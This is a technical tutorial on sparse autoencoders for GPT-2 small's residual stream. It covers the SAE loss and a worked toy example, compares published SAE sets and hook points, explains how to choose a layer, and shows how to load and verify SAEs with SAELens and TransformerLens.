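# Sparse autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small: extracting features and checking the encoding

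## GPT-2 small, its residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an activation vector from a larger network as a short list of active units, then rebuilds the vector from that list. The units are called features, or latents in some papers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs because many features respond to something a person can name, such as thanks or apologies in a short stretch of text. People can rarely interpret the vector's raw numbers this way.

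GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is often used to learn the method because it is small, interpretability researchers have studied it for years, and trained SAEs for it are free to download. The best known are the twelve that Joseph Bloom published in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), one for each layer. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) call Bloom's SAEs the de facto reference release. They ran 300 prompts through GPT-2 small and one of these SAEs in about ten minutes, on a laptop with no separate graphics card.

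Extracting features takes little compute and only a short piece of code. But the code also returns plausible numbers when something has gone wrong, so most of the work is checking for errors.

### The model

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, according to Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-2*. (Older texts give 117 million, a counting error that OpenAI later corrected.) OpenAI trained it on 40 GB of web text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and a leading space is part of the token that follows it. In Hugging Face's documentation of the Transformers library, also titled *GPT-2*, "Hello" has the id 15496 without a leading space and 18435 with one, so the model receives them as different inputs.

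Each token enters as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its place among the 1,024 possible positions in the text. This vector then passes through 12 blocks, numbered from 0 to 11. In each block, an attention layer with 12 heads brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network (the MLP) works on each token by itself. Both parts compute their output from a normalised copy of the vector and add that output to the original.

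This running sum is the residual stream. At the input to block 8, it consists of the token embedding, the position embedding and two additions from each of the eight earlier blocks. In GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at a given token, and any feature computed from it, can't depend on later text.

### Hook points and their names

TransformerLens is a Python library for reading and changing activations while a model runs. It does this through hook points, which TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes as modules at named places in the network that pass their input through unchanged unless the user attaches a function. The function can copy the activation, edit it, or replace it with another tensor of the same shape. An SAE workflow needs to copy the activation to get the SAE's input, and to replace it with the SAE's output to test the reconstruction.

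In TransformerLens, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream as it enters block 8, and `blocks.8.hook_resid_post` is the stream as it leaves. *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (TransformerLens, 2026) shows source code in which a loop passes each block's output directly to the next block, so the `resid_pre` of block *n* is the `resid_post` of block *n* − 1. The `resid_pre` of block 0 is the token embedding plus the position embedding. The model therefore has thirteen distinct residual stream vectors per token: the input to block 0 and the outputs of the twelve blocks.

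The library has lately changed its names. Its newer interface, TransformerBridge, wraps a Hugging Face model directly, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the old names as aliases of new ones:

| Vector | Older name | TransformerBridge name |
|---|---|---|
| Token plus position embedding | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.0.hook_in` |
| Stream between blocks 7 and 8 | `blocks.7.hook_resid_post` or `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.7.hook_out` or `blocks.8.hook_in` |
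| Stream after the last block | `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.11.hook_out` |

The older names appear below because Moghadasi and Ghaderi and much other published work on these SAEs use them. "Layer 8" can mean either the input to block 8 or its output, which are different vectors with different SAEs. Hugging Face's code returns a list of hidden states that starts with the embeddings, so entry 8 is the input to block 8.

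### Why a dictionary of directions

Interpreting GPT-2 small one neuron (a single hidden unit of an MLP) at a time works badly. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. If only a few concepts are present at any one token, the model can give each concept its own direction and tolerate the slight overlap. A given neuron then takes part in representing many unrelated concepts, and the texts that activate it most strongly seem unrelated. The same is true of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream.

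An SAE is meant to recover those directions. It learns an overcomplete dictionary, which is a set of more directions than the stream has dimensions. Bloom's SAEs have 24,576 directions, 32 for each dimension of the stream. With that many directions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a weighted sum, and most of them are useless as explanations. Training therefore favours sparse sums, which have few terms, on the hypothesis that few concepts are present at a time.

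This procedure does not guarantee that the directions it finds are the ones the model uses. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. An infinitely wide SAE with exactly one active feature per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a direction for each, but it would have no interesting structure.

### The standard sparse autoencoder

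Let $x$ be a residual stream vector. The encoder turns it into feature activations $f$, and the decoder turns those into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec} f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The vector $b_{dec}$ acts as an origin. The encoder subtracts it before doing anything else, and the decoder adds it back at the end, so the features only have to account for how $x$ differs from a typical activation. (Gao and colleagues write it $b_{pre}$.)

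For one feature $i$, the encoder takes the dot product of $x - b_{dec}$ with row $i$ of $W_{enc}$, adds $b_{enc,i}$, and outputs the result if it is positive. A negative bias thus sets a threshold that the dot product must exceed for the feature to fire. The decoder multiplies column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, the feature's decoder direction, by the activation and adds the product to the reconstruction. In Bloom's SAEs, the encoder row and the decoder column are separate parameters and may point in different directions.

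With 768 inputs and 24,576 features the shapes are:

- $x$, $\hat{x}$ and $b_{dec}$: 768 numbers each
- $W_{enc}$: 24,576 × 768
- $f$ and $b_{enc}$: 24,576 numbers each
- $W_{dec}$: 768 × 24,576

Code often stores the transposes of the encoder and decoder matrices. An SAE of this size has about 37.8 million parameters, close to a third as many as GPT-2 small. For a prompt of 20 tokens, the encoder takes 20 × 768 residual stream activations and outputs 20 × 24,576 feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The average number of non-zero feature activations per token is called L0.

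Training minimises a sum of two terms over a large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 term, the sum of all feature activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$, pushes most features to zero. Penalising L0, the number of active features, would be more direct, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The length of the decoder directions must also be fixed. Otherwise training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every direction. Published SAEs differ in such details and in extra loss terms, but the two equations above still apply.

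Two variants change only the activation function. TopK keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs at each token and sets the others to zero, which fixes L0 in advance and removes the need for an L1 term. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged.

### A toy example

Take an SAE with two inputs and three features. Let $b_{dec}$ = (2, 0), let each feature use the same direction for encoding and decoding, and let every encoder bias be −0.5. The input is $x$ = (3, 1). Subtracting $b_{dec}$ leaves (1, 1), and the encoder proceeds as follows:

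| Feature | Direction | Dot product with (1, 1) | After the bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (−0.8, −0.6) | −1.4 | −1.9 | 0 |

The decoder computes (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 0.5). The error is (0.5, 0.5), so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Two features are active.

Feature C shows why the sparsity term is needed. Two directions are enough to describe any point in the plane, so with three, (1, 1) has more than one exact description. Activations of 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce it, and so do 1.8, 1.6 and 1, because the contribution of C cancels the surplus in A and B. The first set sums to 2 and the second to 4.4, so an L1 penalty is smaller for the first, in which C is inactive.

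The same penalty also explains the error. The activations 1, 1 and 0 would reconstruct $x$ exactly, but the toy SAE outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the exact code has a squared error of 0 and a penalty of 2, for a loss of 2. The code with 0.5 and 0.5 has a squared error of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, for a loss of 1.5. No other code has a lower loss, because the loss for feature A alone is $(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. A reconstruction halfway between $b_{dec}$ and $x$ therefore minimizes the loss, so the error is not a sign of poor training.

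A real SAE has overlapping directions and uses one set of weights for millions of inputs, so the amount of shrinkage is less exact than in the toy example, but the L1 penalty still pulls activations down. Gao and colleagues describe this as a bias that shrinks all positive activations toward zero. In the toy example, each activation shrinks by $\lambda/2$, whatever the feature's strength. A feature that should have an activation of 10 gets 9.5, one that should have 0.6 gets 0.1, and one that should have 0.4 gets zero. Weak features therefore lose the largest share of their activation. TopK with *k* = 2 and no encoder bias would keep the two dot products and return (3, 1) exactly, as would a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 on the same dot products.

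### Cross-entropy loss

Squared error weights every direction in the residual stream equally, but later blocks may depend heavily on a small component of the vector and hardly at all on a large one. A second measure is therefore based on the model's predictions.

After block 11, GPT-2 normalises the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each of the 50,257 tokens. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss (CE loss) at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.61. By default, TransformerLens averages the loss over all positions and all texts in the batch. A text of *n* tokens has *n* − 1 losses because no token follows the last one.

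Bloom puts the CE loss of unmodified GPT-2 small at about 3.3 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27 for the correct token. A uniform guess over the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8 nats. The model's loss depends on the text. Hugging Face's model card reports perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which ranges from 29 on WikiText2 to 75 on 1BW. A loss measured with an SAE in place is therefore informative only when compared with the unmodified model's loss on the same tokens.

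### Three questions a check can answer

An SAE does not check whether its input comes from the part of the model it was trained on. According to the documentation of SAELens, the library that most people use to load these SAEs, `encode` works on any tensor with the correct input dimension, and the example there uses random numbers. In GPT-2 small, all thirteen residual vectors have 768 entries, as do the outputs of every attention layer and every MLP. Someone who passes the output of block 8 to an SAE trained on that block's input will therefore get no error message, but a list of features, some of which may look sensible.

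Assuming the input $x$ is correct, two tests check whether the SAE's code preserves it. The first compares the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with $x$ directly, as in the toy example. The second replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at the hook point, runs the remaining blocks, and measures how much the CE loss rises. Both tests evaluate the features as a whole, so an SAE can score well even if every individual feature is unintelligible, as would be the case for the infinitely wide SAE of Gao and colleagues.

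A feature may not mean what its label says. Training uses no labels. They are added afterwards, usually by another language model that has seen a sample of texts on which the feature fires. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a mismatch at layer 8 of Bloom's set. Their 300 prompts were sentences in which one person gives another an object, and in 45 of them the object was "the keys". Feature 17,491 fired strongly on those 45 and barely fired on the rest. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, labels it "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts", with an average label score of 96 out of 100, but none of the prompts involved cryptography. They discovered the mismatch only when they compared the feature's activations across the different objects. Neither a check of the hook point nor a perfect reconstruction would have exposed it.

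## Choosing a published set and a layer

Several published sets of SAEs cover the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and the choice among them affects what the features can show. Joseph Bloom released two: the twelve SAEs described above, and a series of eight widths at one layer. OpenAI released TopK SAEs with the paper by Gao and colleagues. Jordan Taylor and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research produced SAEs whose training target is the model's output. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a set for tracing circuits, the chains of components that produce a given behaviour.

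| Set | Hook points | Features | Activation function | Input scaling | Context length | Training tokens | Release name on Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, all layers | `resid_pre`, blocks 0–11 | 24,576 | ReLU | none | 128 | 300 million | `gpt2sm-res-jb` |
| Bloom, feature splitting | `resid_pre`, block 8 | 768 to 98,304 | ReLU | none | 128 | 300 million | `gpt2sm-rfs-jb` |
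| OpenAI v5, 32k | `resid_post`, blocks 0–11 | 32,768 | TopK | mean removed, length set to 1 | 64 | not listed | `gpt2sm-oai-2024` |
| OpenAI v5, 128k | `resid_post`, blocks 0–11 | 131,072 | TopK | mean removed, length set to 1 | 64 | not listed | `gpt2sm-oai-2024` |
| Apollo Research and Taylor | `resid_pre`, blocks 6 and 10 among them | 46,080 | ReLU | none | 128 (doubtful) | 400,000 texts | `gpt2sm-apollojt` |
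| Ge and colleagues | `resid_pre` and `resid_mid`, blocks 0–11 | 24,576 before pruning | ReLU | length set to √768 | 256 | 1 billion | none |

The entry is doubtful because two configuration files are inconsistent. The SAELens-format file for the block 6 SAE lists a context length of 128 and 2 million training tokens. The training file for the block 10 SAE specifies 400,000 text samples, which would average only five tokens each if the total were 2 million. The conversion software probably filled in the first file's figures as defaults.

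### Bloom's training settings

Bloom used the same training settings at all twelve hook points. The text came from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, split into sequences of 128 tokens. The L1 coefficient was 8 × 10⁻⁵ and the learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁴. According to his training logs, in *Jbloom's workspace*, the batch size was 4,096 tokens and each SAE's run took between 2 hours 26 minutes and 3 hours 39 minutes.

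An earlier recipe took 20 hours to train an SAE with about 50,000 features on a billion tokens. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* credits three changes for the improvement over that recipe. The first was to raise the learning rate gradually over the first 5,000 steps, which kept more features alive early in training. The second was to start the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them. This seemed to prevent features that fire on a large share of tokens, which improve the reconstruction but are hard to interpret. The third was to add ghost gradients, an extra loss term that pushes inactive features toward the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

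Soon after publication, a reader found an error in the code for ghost gradients. Bloom investigated and concluded that the ghost gradient term had not worked as intended, that some of the apparent benefit came from using a smaller dictionary, and that the SAEs were still quite good. He did not withdraw them, so the set people use today was trained with the faulty code.

The shared L1 coefficient also affects comparisons between layers. Residual stream vectors get longer with depth. If a vector and its feature activations all grow tenfold, the squared error grows a hundredfold and the L1 term only tenfold, so the penalty has a tenth of its former weight relative to the error. Georg Lang pointed this out to Bloom, who agreed that his recipe encourages sparsity less strongly in later layers. The average number of active features in his set rises from 12 at the input to block 0 to 71 at the input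 to block 9. Some of that rise may come from the model and some probably comes from the recipe, but the two can't be separated using the published SAEs.

For the same reason, a given sparsity coefficient can favor sparsity more strongly in one set than in another. Ge and colleagues also used 8 × 10⁻⁵ for their residual stream SAEs, but they rescaled each input vector to length √768 (about 27.7) and divided the squared error by a measure of variance.

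Bloom's logs contain a thirteenth SAE, for the output of block 11, with an L1 coefficient half as large as the others'. Neuronpedia lists it as `12-res-jb`, although GPT-2 small has no block 12.

### Hook points and context length

Bloom's twelve SAEs use `resid_pre` and OpenAI's twelve per width use `resid_post`, but eleven of the vectors they cover are the same, so the choice matters less than it may seem. The exceptions are Bloom's first SAE and OpenAI's last. Bloom's first takes the bare embeddings as input, so its features can't reflect context. OpenAI's last takes the residual stream after block 11, just before the model turns it into predictions.

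However, Bloom's counterpart to an OpenAI SAE is numbered one block higher. Gao and colleagues did their GPT-2 experiments at "layer 8", which they place three quarters of the way through the network. That fits the output of block 8, after nine of the twelve blocks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also worked at layer 8, but at the input to block 8, after eight blocks. The two papers' results therefore concern vectors one block apart, and the closest match in Bloom's set to OpenAI's layer 8 is his SAE for block 9.

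Ge and colleagues include SAEs for the midpoint of each block (`hook_resid_mid` in TransformerLens), which the other sets leave out. At this point, the attention layer has added its output to the stream and the MLP has not. With SAEs before and after the attention layer, a user can see which features appear because of attention and which because of the MLP. The same team also trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention layers, and transcoders, which are SAE-like networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. Together, these let the team trace a feature back to the features that caused it.

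Unlike the standard SAE, theirs also have no decoder bias, so the encoder works on $x$ directly instead of on $x - b_{dec}$. After training, the team removed every feature whose decoder vector was shorter than 0.99, whose maximum activation was below 1, or which was active on fewer than one token in a million. They then fine-tuned the decoder and a scaling factor for each feature, using the reconstruction error alone, to undo the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. This fine-tuning is an advantage for questions that depend on how strongly features fire. But Neuronpedia does not host the set, so users have to work out for themselves what each feature responds to.

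The context length in the table limits which positions an SAE was trained on. With a training context of 64, it was trained on vectors from only the first 64 of GPT-2 small's 1,024 positions. It will still produce features at later positions, and they may be fine, but the published figures for the set don't cover them. Anyone who works with long texts should measure reconstruction separately at late positions or split the text into pieces no longer than the training context.

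### Width and feature splitting

A wider SAE divides the same activations among more features. A narrow one might have a single feature for numbers, where a wide one has separate features for years, prices and telephone numbers. Researchers call this feature splitting. Both descriptions are valid, but they suit different questions. Checking whether a text mentions any number would mean adding up several features in the wide SAE, while the narrow one may have no feature for prices alone. Splitting also affects experiments that remove a feature, because if three features share a concept, removing one leaves the other two in place.

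Bloom made his second series to study this. All eight SAEs read the input to block 8 and have the same settings apart from width. The logs in *Jbloom's workspace* give these values at the end of training:

| Features | Squared error | Loss recovered | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.0250 | 89.6% | 1 h 59 min |
| 1,536 | 0.0206 | 93.2% | 2 h 03 min |
| 3,072 | 0.0170 | 95.3% | 2 h 13 min |
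| 6,144 | 0.0148 | 96.6% | 2 h 17 min |
| 12,288 | 0.0127 | 97.3% | 2 h 30 min |
| 24,576 | 0.0113 | 97.8% | 3 h 16 min |
| 49,152 | 0.0100 | 97.9% | 4 h 23 min |
| 98,304 | 0.0094 | 98.2% | 7 h 05 min |

"Loss recovered" compares using the SAE's reconstruction with replacing the vector with zeros, which raises the CE loss to 11.28 nats. At 100%, the reconstruction would give the same loss as the original vector. The model's normal loss is about 3.3 nats, so each percentage point equals roughly 0.08 nats. The narrowest SAE therefore adds about 0.8 nats to the loss, the one with 24,576 features about 0.18, and the widest about 0.15.

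The gains from adding features shrink quickly. Going from 768 features to 1,536 recovers 3.6 points, while going from 24,576 to 98,304 recovers 0.4. Differences that small could be partly noise, since each size was trained only once. For reconstruction alone, there is little reason to use more than 24,576 features at this layer.

More features can help with more than reconstruction. Gao and colleagues argue that comparing squared errors across widths is unfair, because a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck and reaches a low error more easily. They also tested the features in other ways, such as checking whether a single feature could predict a known property of a text, like its sentiment. Wider SAEs generally did better on these tests too. When more features were active at once, simple token patterns explained the features less well, but the features predicted known properties better, up to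 a point.

Wider SAEs also take up more space, in proportion to their number of features. The weights of the 49,152-feature SAE in Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small__res_fs49152-jb* take up 302 MB, so one of Bloom's standard SAEs needs about 150 MB and each of OpenAI's 128k SAEs about 800 MB. Loading the SAE for one layer is manageable on a laptop, but loading SAEs for all twelve is inconvenient.

### Training for the model's output

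The SAEs in the sets by Bloom, OpenAI, and Ge and colleagues are all trained to reproduce the activation vector. Squared error does not depend on what the later blocks use, so these SAEs may use some of their few active features to represent components that hardly affect the model's predictions.

End-to-end training replaces the target. It puts the reconstruction into the model during training, as the CE loss test does afterwards, and the loss depends on how much the model's output changes. For Apollo Research's SAE at the input to block 10, the training configuration amounts to this loss, apart from constant scaling factors:

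$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) + \beta\, \|x_{11} - \hat{x}_{11}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

Here $p$ is the model's normal probability distribution over the next token, and $\hat{p}$ is the distribution with the SAE in place. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far $\hat{p}$ departs from $p$. The vector $x_{11}$ is the residual stream at the input to block 11 without the SAE, and $\hat{x}_{11}$ is the same stream with the SAE. The weights are $\alpha$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 0.05 and $\lambda$ = 1.75. The ordinary reconstruction error at block 10, where the SAE sits, has a weight of zero.

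The middle term penalises changes in the stream at block 11. Without it, an SAE could produce the right predictions by a different route through the later blocks, and its features would then describe a computation the model does not normally perform. The penalty makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

The relevant test for these SAEs is the change in the model's loss, not variance explained. Their reconstructions can lie far from the original vectors and still meet the training objective, so low variance explained is not a sign of a wrong hook point or a bad SAE. The end-to-end features suit questions about what the model uses to make its predictions. For questions about what information the stream contains at some layer, including information the model doesn't use, a set trained with a reconstruction target is safer.

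### Choosing a layer by the question

At a given hook point, the stream contains only what the embeddings and earlier blocks have written, and a change made there can affect only later blocks. So if block *n* is the component of interest, its input shows what it can read, and comparing that with the input to block *n* + 1 shows what it has contributed.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi, for example, looked for features that distinguish GPT-2 small's failures from its successes at indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the recipient's name. They give two reasons for using the SAE at the input to block 8. The attention heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence are in later blocks, so the stream at block 8 should already represent the candidate answers. Neuronpedia's catalogue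 of Bloom's features is also among the most thorough at this layer, which helps with interpreting the features they find.

The first reason holds up against the more detailed map in Ge and colleagues, who traced the same task and found the same heads as earlier work:

| Heads | What they do | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | attend to the token just before | 2, 3, 4 |
| Induction heads | detect that a name has occurred before | 5, 6 |
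| S-inhibition heads | suppress the repeated name | 7, 8 |
| Name mover heads | copy the recipient's name | 9 |

At the input to block 8, the model has processed the repetition, and two of the three S-inhibition heads on the list have run. The third, which is in block 8, and the name movers have not. This hook point is therefore good for finding features that steer the choice of name, and changing such a feature can still affect the name movers. Finding the copied answer would require the input to block 10, where a change would come too late to influence the copying.

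The second reason is reasonable, but it is based on convenience and isn't evidence of where the model does its computation. Researchers who have to interpret dozens of the 24,576 candidate features by hand benefit a great deal from existing labels, as long as they check them. Layer 8 also has the feature splitting series, so a user can encode the same vector with SAEs of eight widths and see whether a finding depends on the width.

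For many questions, no one has identified the relevant heads. Bloom's examples give a rough idea of what to expect at different depths, although he describes them as anecdotal. At layer 2, he found a feature that fires on the letter "c" when the tokeniser has split it from the rest of a word, and another that promotes the first names of presidents. The feature for thanks and apologies comes from layer 5. At layer 10, he found one for violence and conflict. These examples suggest using the early layers for questions about spelling and tokens, and the middle or later layers for questions about the meaning of a passage. Gao and colleagues chose layer 8 because they wanted a layer near the end that would contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

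If there is no reason to prefer one layer, it is safest to run the analysis at several. Twelve of Bloom's SAEs take up about 1.8 GB, and one run of the model produces the inputs for all of them. A result from one layer may not hold at others. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) clusters 2,048 features from Bloom's SAE at block 6 by the tokens that occur near their strong activations, and lists other layers and other kinds of SAE as future work for this reason.

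### What recent work uses

Bloom's set remains the usual choice in 2026. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used it at block 8, and Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues used it at block 6. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, used both Bloom's set and OpenAI's v5. They replace a published SAE's activation function with a trainable one and measure the improvement, so they needed both a ReLU SAE (Bloom's) and a TopK SAE (v5). Their JumpReLU SAEs came from two other models, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B.

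Studies that follow features through every layer of the model need a set of SAEs that covers all layers at the same width. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses SAEs with about 32,000 features at the output of all twelve blocks, which fits OpenAI's 32k set. It removes chosen features by subtracting their decoder contributions from the original stream, which keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

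As of November 2026, Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* lists eight releases for the model. Four are in the table above. The others are an older OpenAI set from December 2023, a set for the attention layers from March 2024, and two additions from November 2026: ICA Lens, by Sida Liu, Feijiang Han and colleagues, and the model's own MLP neurons. The newest SAEs on the list date from July 2024, so anyone who wants to use later training methods on GPT-2 small will mostly have to train or adapt an SAE, as Yin and colleagues did. The age of the sets is not much of a drawback for learning the method or comparing results with published ones.

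### Feature numbers

A feature's number is only its position in the weight matrices. Swapping two rows of the encoder matrix, along with the matching encoder biases and decoder columns, swaps the two features' numbers but leaves every reconstruction the same. Training doesn't favor any particular order, so feature 308 in one SAE has no connection with feature 308 in another.

This holds even when two SAEs look interchangeable. Bloom's main set and his feature splitting series each include an SAE with 24,576 features at the input to block 8. The training logs list the same data, settings and random seed for both, and the model card, jbloom's *Feature Splitting SAEs*, describes the method as identical to the main set's. Neuronpedia gives feature 308 in the main set two automatic labels, one about words for research and investigation and one about words that contain "ear" (as "research" does).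 It labels feature 308 in the other SAE "measurements or comparisons of sizes". At the end of training, the ghost gradient term was active in the first run and zero in the second. That may be why the SAEs diverged, but a user could not tell from the release names or the configurations that the runs differed in this way.

Finding a feature's counterpart in another SAE requires comparing the features themselves rather than their numbers. Neuronpedia's feature pages list the features with the most similar directions, by cosine similarity, in an SAE the user chooses. A feature with a high cosine similarity is a good candidate, and running both SAEs on the same text shows whether the two features fire on the same tokens. There may be no single counterpart, especially if the SAEs differ in width and the feature has split. A reference to a feature needs the release and the hook point as well as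 the number, as in "feature 308 of `gpt2-small-res-jb` at `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`".

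## Loading the autoencoder together with the right model

According to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the loader in Bloom's original code took the path to a saved SAE and returned the model used in training, the SAE, and a source of tokens and activations. Loading them together made them hard to mismatch. SAELens loads only the SAE, so the user has to choose the model, the options for loading it and where to read the activations, and most wrong choices produce no error message.

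### The loading call

```python
import torch
from sae_lens import SAE

device = "cuda" if torch.cuda.is_available() else "cpu"

release = "gpt2-small-res-jb"          # which set
sae_id = "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre"     # which SAE in the set

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release=release, sae_id=sae_id, device=device)
```

The `release` argument selects the set, and `sae_id` selects one SAE in it. The id is the same as the hook point in Bloom's main set, but not in every set. Neuronpedia's names for the set and the SAE are `gpt2sm-res-jb` and `8-res-jb`, but SAELens does not use either as a release name. The SAE and the model must be on the same `device`, or PyTorch raises an error.

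According to the SAELens documentation, `release` can also be the name of a Hugging Face repository, with `sae_id` as the path inside it. For this SAE, the two values would be `jbloom/GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted` and `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`. The short release name is safer because SAELens has a registry of known sets of SAEs, which can supply settings missing from an old repository's configuration file.

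The first call downloads the SAE. In jbloom's *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, each SAE has a folder with a 1.27 kB configuration file, a 151 MB weights file and a 98.4 kB sparsity file, which stores four bytes for each of the 24,576 features. Bloom uploaded the weights in this format so that people could load them without his old training code. `SAE.load_from_disk` loads a local copy.

### Reading the configuration back

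It takes a few lines to confirm that the right SAE has arrived:

```python
cfg, meta = sae.cfg, sae.cfg.metadata

print(cfg.d_in, cfg.d_sae)                # 768 24576
print(meta.model_name, meta.hook_name)    # gpt2-small blocks.8.hook_resid_pre
print(meta.context_size)                  # 128
print(meta.prepend_bos)                   # whether texts start with a BOS token
print(cfg.apply_b_dec_to_input)           # whether the encoder subtracts b_dec
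print(cfg.normalize_activations)          # input scaling, if any
```

These values can be checked against each SAE's page on Neuronpedia. The page for block 6, *6-res-jb*, lists the same width and context size, the hook point `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre` and 32-bit floating-point weights.

The model name matters because the vector's width rules out only some wrong models. GPT-2 medium has a residual stream of 1,024 numbers, so its activations cause a shape error. Pythia-160m, however, has 768 numbers and 12 blocks, with the same hook names in TransformerLens, and a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 small has the same shapes throughout. Both run without complaint. (`gpt2-small` in TransformerLens and `gpt2` on Hugging Face are the same model.)

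SAELens stores the weight matrices as the transposes of those in the equations above, so `W_enc` is 768 × 24,576 and `W_dec` is 24,576 × 768. The decoder direction of feature 308 is therefore `sae.W_dec[308]`, and its encoder weights are `sae.W_enc[:, 308]`. `sae.W_enc[308]` doesn't raise an error either, but it returns the weights from coordinate 308 of the residual stream to every feature.

### What changed in version 6

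Since SAELens 6.0.0, released on 14 July 2025 according to piwheels' *sae-lens* release list, `SAE.from_pretrained` has returned only the SAE. Earlier versions returned three values: the SAE, a dictionary of its original settings, and a sparsity tensor of how often each feature fired.

Older tutorials have a line of this form:

```python
sae, cfg_dict, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained(...)
```

According to the SAELens migration guide, code that unpacks three values from `SAE.from_pretrained` will still run, with a deprecation warning. Such code is still common. Bloom and Chanin (2024) use the three-value call to load the block 8 SAE in *SAELens Training*, and Hugging Face's instructions for jbloom's *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted* still include it. New code, however, fails on an old installation. Under version 5, `sae = SAE.from_pretrained(...)` stores all three values in a tuple, so the next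 line that calls `sae.encode` raises an attribute error.

In version 6, settings that describe the training, such as the hook name, moved from `sae.cfg` to `sae.cfg.metadata`. A tutorial that reads `sae.cfg.hook_name` or `sae.cfg.prepend_bos` therefore stops with an attribute error, which is fixed by changing the path to `sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name` or `sae.cfg.metadata.prepend_bos`. The library's official notebooks also had to be corrected for `prepend_bos`, on 10 October 2025, almost three months after version 6 appeared (SAELens, *Releases*, 2025).

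The sparsity tensor now needs a separate call:

```python
sae, cfg_dict, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity(
    release=release, sae_id=sae_id, device=device
)
```

There is some confusion about the name. The migration guide has `load_from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity`, while the newer SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* has the name without `load_`. Nous Research, an AI company with its own guide to SAELens, also leaves out `load_`, so the shorter name is the one to try first. This line prints whichever name the installed version has:

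```python
print([name for name in dir(SAE) if "sparsity" in name])
```

The dictionary of original settings is worth keeping for Bloom's SAEs. Version 6 removed the options to train with ghost gradients and to choose the decoder bias's starting point, which is now always zero. Repeating Bloom's training exactly requires an older version of the code.

### Weight processing

TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights on loading to make them easier to analyse. `from_pretrained` does this by default, and `from_pretrained_no_processing` does not. There are five options:

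| Option | Effect on the weights | Default | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | moves each LayerNorm's learned scale and shift into the next linear layer | on | unchanged |
| `center_writing_weights` | removes the mean from everything the model writes to the stream | on | loses its mean |
| `center_unembed` | removes the mean over the vocabulary from the output matrix | on | unchanged |
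| `fold_value_biases` | moves the attention heads' value biases into the attention layer's output bias | on | unchanged |
| `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` | rewrites pairs of attention matrices without changing their products | off | unchanged |

Only `center_writing_weights` matters for an SAE on the residual stream. The "mean" here is the average of the 768 entries of a single vector, not an average over tokens. For example, the vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2, and centring turns it into (1, −1).

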